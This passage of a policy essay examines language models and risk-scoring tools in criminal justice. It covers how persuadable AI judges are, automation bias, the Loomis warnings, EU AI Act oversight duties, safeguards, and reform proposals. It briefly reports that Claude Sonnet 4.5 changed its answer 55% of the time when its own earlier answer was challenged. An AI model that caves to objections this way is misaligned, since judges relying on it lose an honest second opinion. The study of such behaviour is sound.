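The law supplied an answer in most of these cases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 harder cases, all real disputes from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or settings acted as judge.

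Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate should win half the time. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n cases against each other, the measure of persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

A 75–25 split over 100 cases gives 50/200, or 0.25. This split would occur if the better advocate automatically won half of the cases and coin flips decided the other half.

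The table's first column of results shows how often the strongest advocate beat the weakest. The next shows how often the winner changed when the two sides' arguments appeared in the opposite order. For the last column, the model decided a case without arguments, then considered it again from scratch with an argument only for the side it had ruled against.

| Model acting as judge | Strongest advocate wins | Order changes the winner | One-sided argument changes the answer |
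|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(The Gemini and Claude figures are for their larger reasoning allowance, and the GPT-5.1 figures are for medium effort.)

The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) warned in June that AI judges can be "very persuadable". Some models are much easier to persuade than others. GPT-5 nano looks the hardest to persuade in the first column, but the other columns suggest that it simply couldn't tell good arguments from bad.

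Courts hear both sides because one may raise a point the judge hadn't considered, so being open to persuasion isn't a fault in itself. Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges the same way, so we can't tell from their results whether models are more easily swayed than people. When two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, they agreed on the better one in only 100, hardly more than chance.

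The effect of order is much harder to defend, because order has no legal relevance. Even the most consistent model in the table changed its answer in about one case in nine when the order changed. A court could reduce the problem by running each case in both orders and reading the draft especially carefully if the answers differ.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given its own earlier answer followed by an argument against it, it changed its answer 55% of the time, compared with 11% when it was given only the argument. If a judge objects to an AI assistant's draft, the assistant might therefore agree because she objected, and she might mistake that agreement for a second opinion.

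### Beliefs that rest on older models

Error rates from older language models are a poor guide to what a well-designed tool would do now, because a court can give a model the sources it needs. Many lawyers believe that language models constantly make up law, and *Judge AI* cites a finding by Dahl and colleagues (2024) that models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of legal queries. Those models dated from 2023 or earlier and answered without looking anything up. In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 was given all the sources, and Posner and Saran found its opinions clear and accurate in every run. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-5 would invent cases without them.

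Some models now usually give the same answer when asked to decide a case again, contrary to another common belief. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide the same disputes repeatedly, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the disputes. In Suttle and Lillis's study, the larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave their usual answer to a hard case 89% to 97% of the time when they saw no arguments. The two studies measure consistency differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

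A newer model isn't always better. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4o but did far worse on the car accident case. The strongest results here, from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are already out of date because the companies have released newer models. A court needs to test the exact model it plans to use on the kinds of cases it hears, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

Judges rarely have a good way to do this. Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin propose a secure system, run by the judiciary, where judges could try the most advanced models, in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026). They describe a July 2025 test in which the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer questions that Supreme Court justices had asked him in a real case. Claude sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky concluded that an AI lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

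A judge who caught ChatGPT inventing a case in 2023 and hasn't tried a newer model since may now be relying on such tools too little. King County's rule against AI-assisted reports may have the same problem if it is based only on errors that AI tools made in 2024. The rule is better justified if it is meant to ensure that an officer's sworn account comes from her own memory, because that reason would still apply if the models became more accurate.

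### What waiting costs

Refusing a useful tool can also harm defendants. Klapper argues that courts can't hire enough people to keep up with their backlogs. Someone waiting in jail can lose a job or a home before any court has found him guilty. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) found that detention before trial also makes a conviction more likely, mainly because more people plead guilty.

Suppose 1,000 prisoners have asked a court to review their convictions, and 50 of them should go free. If the court decides 250 petitions a year, the average wait is about two years. If drafting software doubled that pace, it would fall to one year, and the 50 people would together spend 50 fewer years in prison. But a misleading draft could also cause a judge to reject a good petition. If each such mistake kept someone in prison for ten more years, the software would do more harm than good once it caused more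 than five additional mistakes.

The result depends heavily on how much time the software saves. If it made the court only 10% faster, the 50 people would save about nine years between them, and one additional mistake would outweigh that. The Manchester trial is a reason not to assume large savings. Software also can't shorten a wait for a hearing room or a defense lawyer.

A language model might be more useful to people without enough legal help if it assists their defense than if it drafts rulings for a judge. A public defender with 80 clients can't watch every hour of body-camera video, but a model could search the transcripts for statements that differ from the police report. She could then check those passages herself, which is much quicker than finding them. She would lose a few minutes if a lead turned out to be wrong, while an error in a draft ruling could put her client in jail.

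The one-sided test by Suttle and Lillis suggests that a missing lawyer could matter a lot if a court used a model to draft rulings. If only the prosecution submits an argument, a model like DeepSeek 3.1 might adopt it most of the time, even when the model would otherwise have favored the defendant. The larger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did this much less often, but a court would still be wise to have a model write the strongest case for an unrepresented defendant before it drafts anything for the judge.

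### Ability and the right to decide

Applying the law better than most judges wouldn't give a model the right to sentence anyone. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner gave three reasons in his 2026 lecture to doubt that AI will replace judges soon. First, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Second, judges belong to a system of courts that would be hard to reproduce artificially. Third, models learn from written opinions, which make judging look more mechanical than it is.

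The first of these applies to people too, since the federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. The argument about institutions is stronger, because an appeals court can reverse a judge who misuses her discretion, and in many states voters can remove her.

This matters most when the law allows more than one answer. A model can be better than a judge at finding the controlling precedent, but it can't be more accurate about how much mercy a 20-year-old deserves if the law leaves that to the court. Posner wants a human to decide cases that could go either way "so we can argue about it."

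## Whether warnings, training and human review prevent misplaced trust

Courts and legislatures usually respond to worries about AI by requiring that a human make the decision. Scottish Legal News' *England*, for example, reports that the judiciary of England and Wales allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions. Such a rule settles who is responsible, but whether it prevents mistakes depends on what the human does with the tool's output.

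### Loomis and the five warnings

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

He appealed, partly because he couldn't examine the secret formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required presentence reports containing a score to warn the judge that:

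- the maker keeps the formula secret;
- the scores are based on group data and can't identify a particular person as high risk;
- nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- its developers designed it to help corrections staff after sentencing, not to help judges choose a sentence.

The sentencing judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. He may be right, but no one, including him, can check, because he saw the score before sentencing Loomis.

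Each warning is a good reason for doubt, but none helps a judge work out how much to discount a score of 8 out of 10. A judge might take the warnings so seriously that she ignores a useful score, or she might stop noticing them after her first hundred files.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the duty on the tool's maker. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. High-risk systems include many that police use to estimate the risk of reoffending and many that help judges research and apply the law.

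These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and EU governments agreed that year to postpone them for uses like these until December 2, 2027.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran several of the laboratory experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge.

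*Loomis* illustrates his second argument. The court accepted a secret formula that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, largely because a judge would make the final decision. Responsibility then falls on officials who didn't build the tool and can't inspect it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of the UK Parliament, similarly criticizes technology companies that pass liability to the organizations using their systems.

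One argument for keeping human review is that removing it would be worse. If a clerk enters another man's conviction in a defendant's record, a judge who reads the file might notice, while a system with no reviewer would act on the wrong score every time. In Dane County, following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval. If an agency can't show this, Green thinks it should reject the tool rather than automate the decision. This proposal is more demanding than Article 14 and seems better supported by the evidence. Its weakness is that it doesn't test decisions made without the tool. New York's bail judges made many avoidable errors without a risk score, so rejecting an imperfect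 tool can leave people in jail unnecessarily.

### Warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 people with jury experience 50 past cases in which the outcome was known, along with a machine's prediction for each. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also didn't get better at identifying who would reoffend.

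The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings in simpler language or added that the machine wasn't very accurate. Warnings clearly affected decisions only when the researchers made them graphic and also told participants the outcomes and paid them for correct answers. Participants then followed the advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth, so the warnings caused under-reliance without fixing over-reliance.

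These participants weren't judges, and a judge might understand the warnings better. But she would see the same text in every file, which makes it easier to ignore. A warning about a specific gap, such as OxRec's failure to account for psychosis, would probably be more useful, because staff would know which scores to question. I know of no test of such warnings in a court.

### Training

Training most often consists of telling people about automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this can't prevent it. Letting people experience a tool's failures may work better. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial plant with a computer's help. Those who had received some wrong advice during training checked later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

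That study was very small, and its participants could look up the right answer. It suggests that police could learn to check face matches by practicing on incorrect ones. It is less relevant to risk scores, because officials cannot check in advance whether a particular person will miss court. Training only on the tool's failures might also produce the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, so practice cases should include some in which the tool is right and the official's first impression is wrong.

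### Deciding before seeing the score

Another safeguard is to make officials record their own judgment before they see the computer's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting such advice. Its 199 participants answered questions about healthy meals. As a group, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the advice. People tended to dislike the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for a court that needs busy judges to cooperate.

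The results for risk scores are mixed. Green and Chen found that people did better if they gave their own answer before seeing the score, while Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, the warnings failed whether or not people answered first.

Recording a first judgment is still worth doing, because an agency could then measure how often its staff give way to the tool.

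### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

Once a person has made a first estimate, a program can also use it to determine whether to show them advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen trained such a program on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment. It used facts about the defendant, the risk score and the person's estimate, and showed the score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the estimate.

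In the main experiment, 1,096 people recruited online each estimated the risk that 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. Everyone gave their own estimate first. Estimates above 30% counted as "high risk".

| | Never saw the score | Always saw the score | Saw it when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| False positive rate | 53% | 38% | 23% |
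| False negative rate | 36% | 42% | 51% |
| How far people moved toward the score | – | 32% | 81% |

Another group saw the score in randomly chosen cases and averaged only 0.755, so the benefit came from choosing when to show the score, not just from showing it less often. The risk tool alone reached about 0.80.

Selective advice clearly reduced under-reliance. People who saw the score every time mostly ignored it, perhaps because they got used to it. In the group with random timing, the score had more influence on people who saw it less often.

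The effect on over-reliance is less certain. Noti and Chen report that the program showed the score in 37% of cases and made the right choice about whether to show it in 74%. These and their other figures imply that in about a third of the cases where the program showed the score, the person's own estimate was already at least as accurate. People who move 81% of the way toward such advice will sometimes replace a good estimate with a worse one.

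The safeguard also changed which mistakes people made. If a third of 100 defendants would break their terms, selective advice would lead to about ten fewer false positives than constant advice, but three more false negatives. Selective advice is therefore better unless a false negative is more than about three times as bad as a false positive, and many of the estimates of this ratio that Chouldechova cites are higher than three.

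The gain in average accuracy was also small. If a third of the defendants broke their terms, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, the same as the people who got selective advice.

People without advice put the risk at zero in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their others. The risk tool never gave a zero. People who saw its score every time almost stopped giving zeros too, while those with selective advice still gave them in 11% of cases. Constantly seeing a tool's scores may therefore lead people to copy its weaknesses.

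A court would find this design hard to adopt. The program must learn when advice helps, but because of selective labels, it could learn only from people whom judges released. A defense lawyer would have good reason to object if the program hid a low score because it predicted that the judge would decide well without seeing the score.

### Written reasons for overrides

Requiring officials to give reasons for overriding a score makes it harder to reject one on a whim. Whether this helps depends on how good their overrides are. Suppose the tool in the earlier example, which is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, is used with such a requirement, and overrides fall from 300 to 150 with no change in their quality.

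| Share of overrides in which the tool was wrong | Correct decisions with 300 overrides | With 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 670 | 685 |
| 60% | 760 | 730 |

The requirement improves the first judge's decisions by reducing her under-reliance, but it makes the second judge's decisions worse. If writing reasons also made officials drop their weakest objections first, both judges' decisions could improve. I haven't seen a study that tests this in a court.

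Officials who must explain only their disagreements with the tool have an incentive to agree with it. A fairer rule would require reasons for a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the tool. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) offers some support for this. It found that students on a simulated flight made fewer automation errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

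### Probabilities and explanations

Bliss and colleagues want tools to replace labels such as "high risk" with statements such as "7% probability of rearrest for a violent felony during the pretrial period". They cite an experiment by Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018) in which mock jurors greatly overestimated the probabilities that such labels represent. They also want tools to separate felonies from misdemeanors and to report when a defendant's record is so unusual that the estimate is less certain.

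Stating risk as a probability should reduce over-reliance on alarming labels, and it could reduce under-reliance by judges who ignore a label because they don't know what it means. It might also have helped in Virginia, where crossing a cutoff by one point was associated with a much longer sentence. But a probability is only useful if it is accurate for the county where it is used, and the same score can correspond to very different risks in different counties. Green and Chen's participants saw percentages but still did worse than the tool.

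Explanations have worked less well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explaining an AI's advice made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Explanations didn't improve police officers' decisions in either of the predictive policing experiments described earlier.

Bliss and colleagues distinguish such explanations from transparency, which means disclosing the data, the factors and the weights. A judge with five minutes may get little from a table of weights, but a defense lawyer or auditor can use it to find errors. Inspectors could prove that the Dutch software was wrong because OxRec's formula was published. Transparency therefore protects against over-reliance mainly when people other than the decision-maker check the disclosed information.

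### Corroboration that doesn't depend on the tool

For face matches, the most promising safeguard is evidence that would exist even if the software had never run. In the earlier example, only ten of 100 matches were right, and a photo lineup raised the share of guilty suspects to just 11%. Police might instead check phone or bank records and find that nine of the ten guilty people and five of the 90 innocent people were near the crime. Nine of the remaining 14 suspects, or 64%, would then be guilty.

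Article 14 has a weaker version of this rule. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote identification system before anyone acts on it, though governments may exempt police and border agencies if they consider this disproportionate. Two people who compare the same two photographs can both mistake a lookalike for the suspect, so their checks provide much less protection than one bank record.

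Detroit has a better rule. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, the city agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a photo lineup, without independent evidence. No experiment has measured how many wrongful arrests such a rule prevents, but the reasoning is strong, and several of the known wrongful arrests would have been unlikely under it. The rule could also reduce under-reliance, since a department with firm limits on arrests has less reason to avoid face search.

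### Tests with known errors

A court cannot tell from any of these safeguards whether its own staff catch mistakes. It could test staff by giving them mistakes that managers already know about. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and Houston's forensic laboratory slips mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work.

A court could test judges with realistic practice files, some containing a conviction that belongs to someone else, because it can't show false scores to a judge who is deciding a real person's bail. A police department could test officers in the same way, by removing the suspect's explanation from a report drafted by a language model and seeing whether officers put it back.

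The files must also include correct scores that look surprising, or an officer who rejects everything would get full marks. Mixed tests can measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, and knowing that tests are coming may also make staff more careful. Small tests are imprecise, though. If staff catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about ten points either way.

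Staff at the Allegheny County hotline did fairly well in an accidental version of this test, which is a good reason not to apply Green's pessimism about human oversight to every workplace.

### Four policy positions

Current proposals differ in how much evidence they demand before a tool may influence someone's liberty, and in who has to supply it.

The Law Commission of Ontario favors legislation. Its final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), followed consultations with more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). No Canadian government has passed laws on the use of AI by police or criminal courts, according to a commission statement quoted in So's *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (2026). The commission wants risk categories, mandatory disclosure, impact assessments and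 continuous audits, under a precautionary principle. Its *Project Overview* adds a public registry and a dedicated supervisory body.

It also recommends more funding for legal aid, so that defense lawyers can challenge AI evidence. This may reduce over-reliance more than another warning would, because those lawyers would be paid to look for mistakes.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) recommends a procedure for agencies considering an AI tool. An agency should pause if it can't explain what problem the tool would solve or why it is better than the alternatives. It should then screen out prohibited uses, such as a system that detains people with no possibility of substantial human review. Tools that pass need a contract that the agency can terminate, a formal reassessment at least once a year and, if the risk is substantial, independent validation.

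The framework is more specific than Article 14 about human oversight. Under it, reviewers need information, enough time, training, the authority to override, documentation and accountability. By that standard, a judge who turns straight to the score because she has no time to read the file isn't providing meaningful oversight. The framework also covers chatbots that staff start using without a formal purchase, as a law clerk in Mississippi did with Perplexity.

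In September 2026 the Council published three case studies on police reports, public defenders and prison classification. Roberts (2026) explains in *Critical Case Studies* that they apply the framework to hypothetical uses, so they illustrate how an agency might reason but aren't evidence that the procedure works. Agencies can also ignore the procedure. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* examines how Congress, states and others could put the Council's recommendations into force. The report appeared a week after the White House called for a federal policy that would override state AI laws.

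The Center for Justice Innovation, a nonprofit, has proposed a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that affects people's liberty or poses a substantial risk of harm (Adler, Antoine and Varshney, *A Line in the Sand*, 2025). The proposal would still allow AI to summarize case notes or match people with housing and services, after testing on realistic data. The center now also offers help to jurisdictions that are considering AI (*Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System*). This is compatible with the proposal because the pause would cover only high-stakes uses.

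The moratorium is meant to allow a thorough assessment, but it would make part of that assessment difficult. Researchers could still run a tool without showing judges its scores and compare its predictions with what released people did, but they would have to show some judges the scores to learn how judges respond to them. Unless the moratorium made an exception for trials like the one in Dane County, it could continue indefinitely for lack of the evidence needed to end it.

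The moratorium's scope is also unclear. Adler and colleagues describe pretrial risk assessments as "an earlier technology". If these assessments don't count as AI, courts could keep a weak old tool but not replace it with a better AI tool.

Supporters of wider use point out that delay also does harm. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, argues that reforms in New York have stalled partly because they require overworked staff to examine cases more closely, and that hiring enough people would cost too much. Bliss and colleagues would use AI if it makes the whole system, including the people in it, fairer and more accurate. They would exclude secret formulas from decisions about detention, sentencing, parole and prison classification, and would regularly audit each tool on local data.

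### When a tool should do more, do less or go

Each position implies different conditions for expanding a tool's role or ending it.

| | More delegation | Less delegation or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Law Commission of Ontario | The tool meets the requirements for its risk category | Audits or the supervisory body find a problem |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Validation and approval at each phase | It fails the prohibited-use screen or a yearly reassessment |
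| Adler and colleagues | A thorough assessment justifies ending the pause | It affects liberty or risks substantial harm |
| Bliss and colleagues | People decide more accurately and fairly with it | They don't, or its formula is secret |

Agencies can't apply most of these conditions without a numerical threshold. The Council on Criminal Justice comes closest to setting one, because it asks agencies to decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the investment. A probation service could set similar thresholds for withdrawing or limiting a tool. For example, it might suspend the tool if 25% of people with a predicted risk of 15% reoffend, or stop treating its answer as the default if staff catch fewer than half of the planted errors.

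Michigan has a chance to do this, because its prisons were due to begin testing a new classification system on December 1, 2026, before the state decides on wider use. According to *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026), officials expect predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate, but their announcement doesn't explain how they calculated that figure. If the current system were right 60% of the time, the new one could be right 78% of the time, or 72% if "30% more accurate" means 30% fewer errors.

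The developer's software also records every override, and Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification* presents clusters of overrides as a reason to re-evaluate the scoring model. Such clusters are a sensible reason to investigate, but not to change the model automatically. Staff might override many scores for one group because the model is out of date, or because they share a prejudice about that group. Michigan would need to check how those prisoners behaved before deciding whether to correct the software or the staff.
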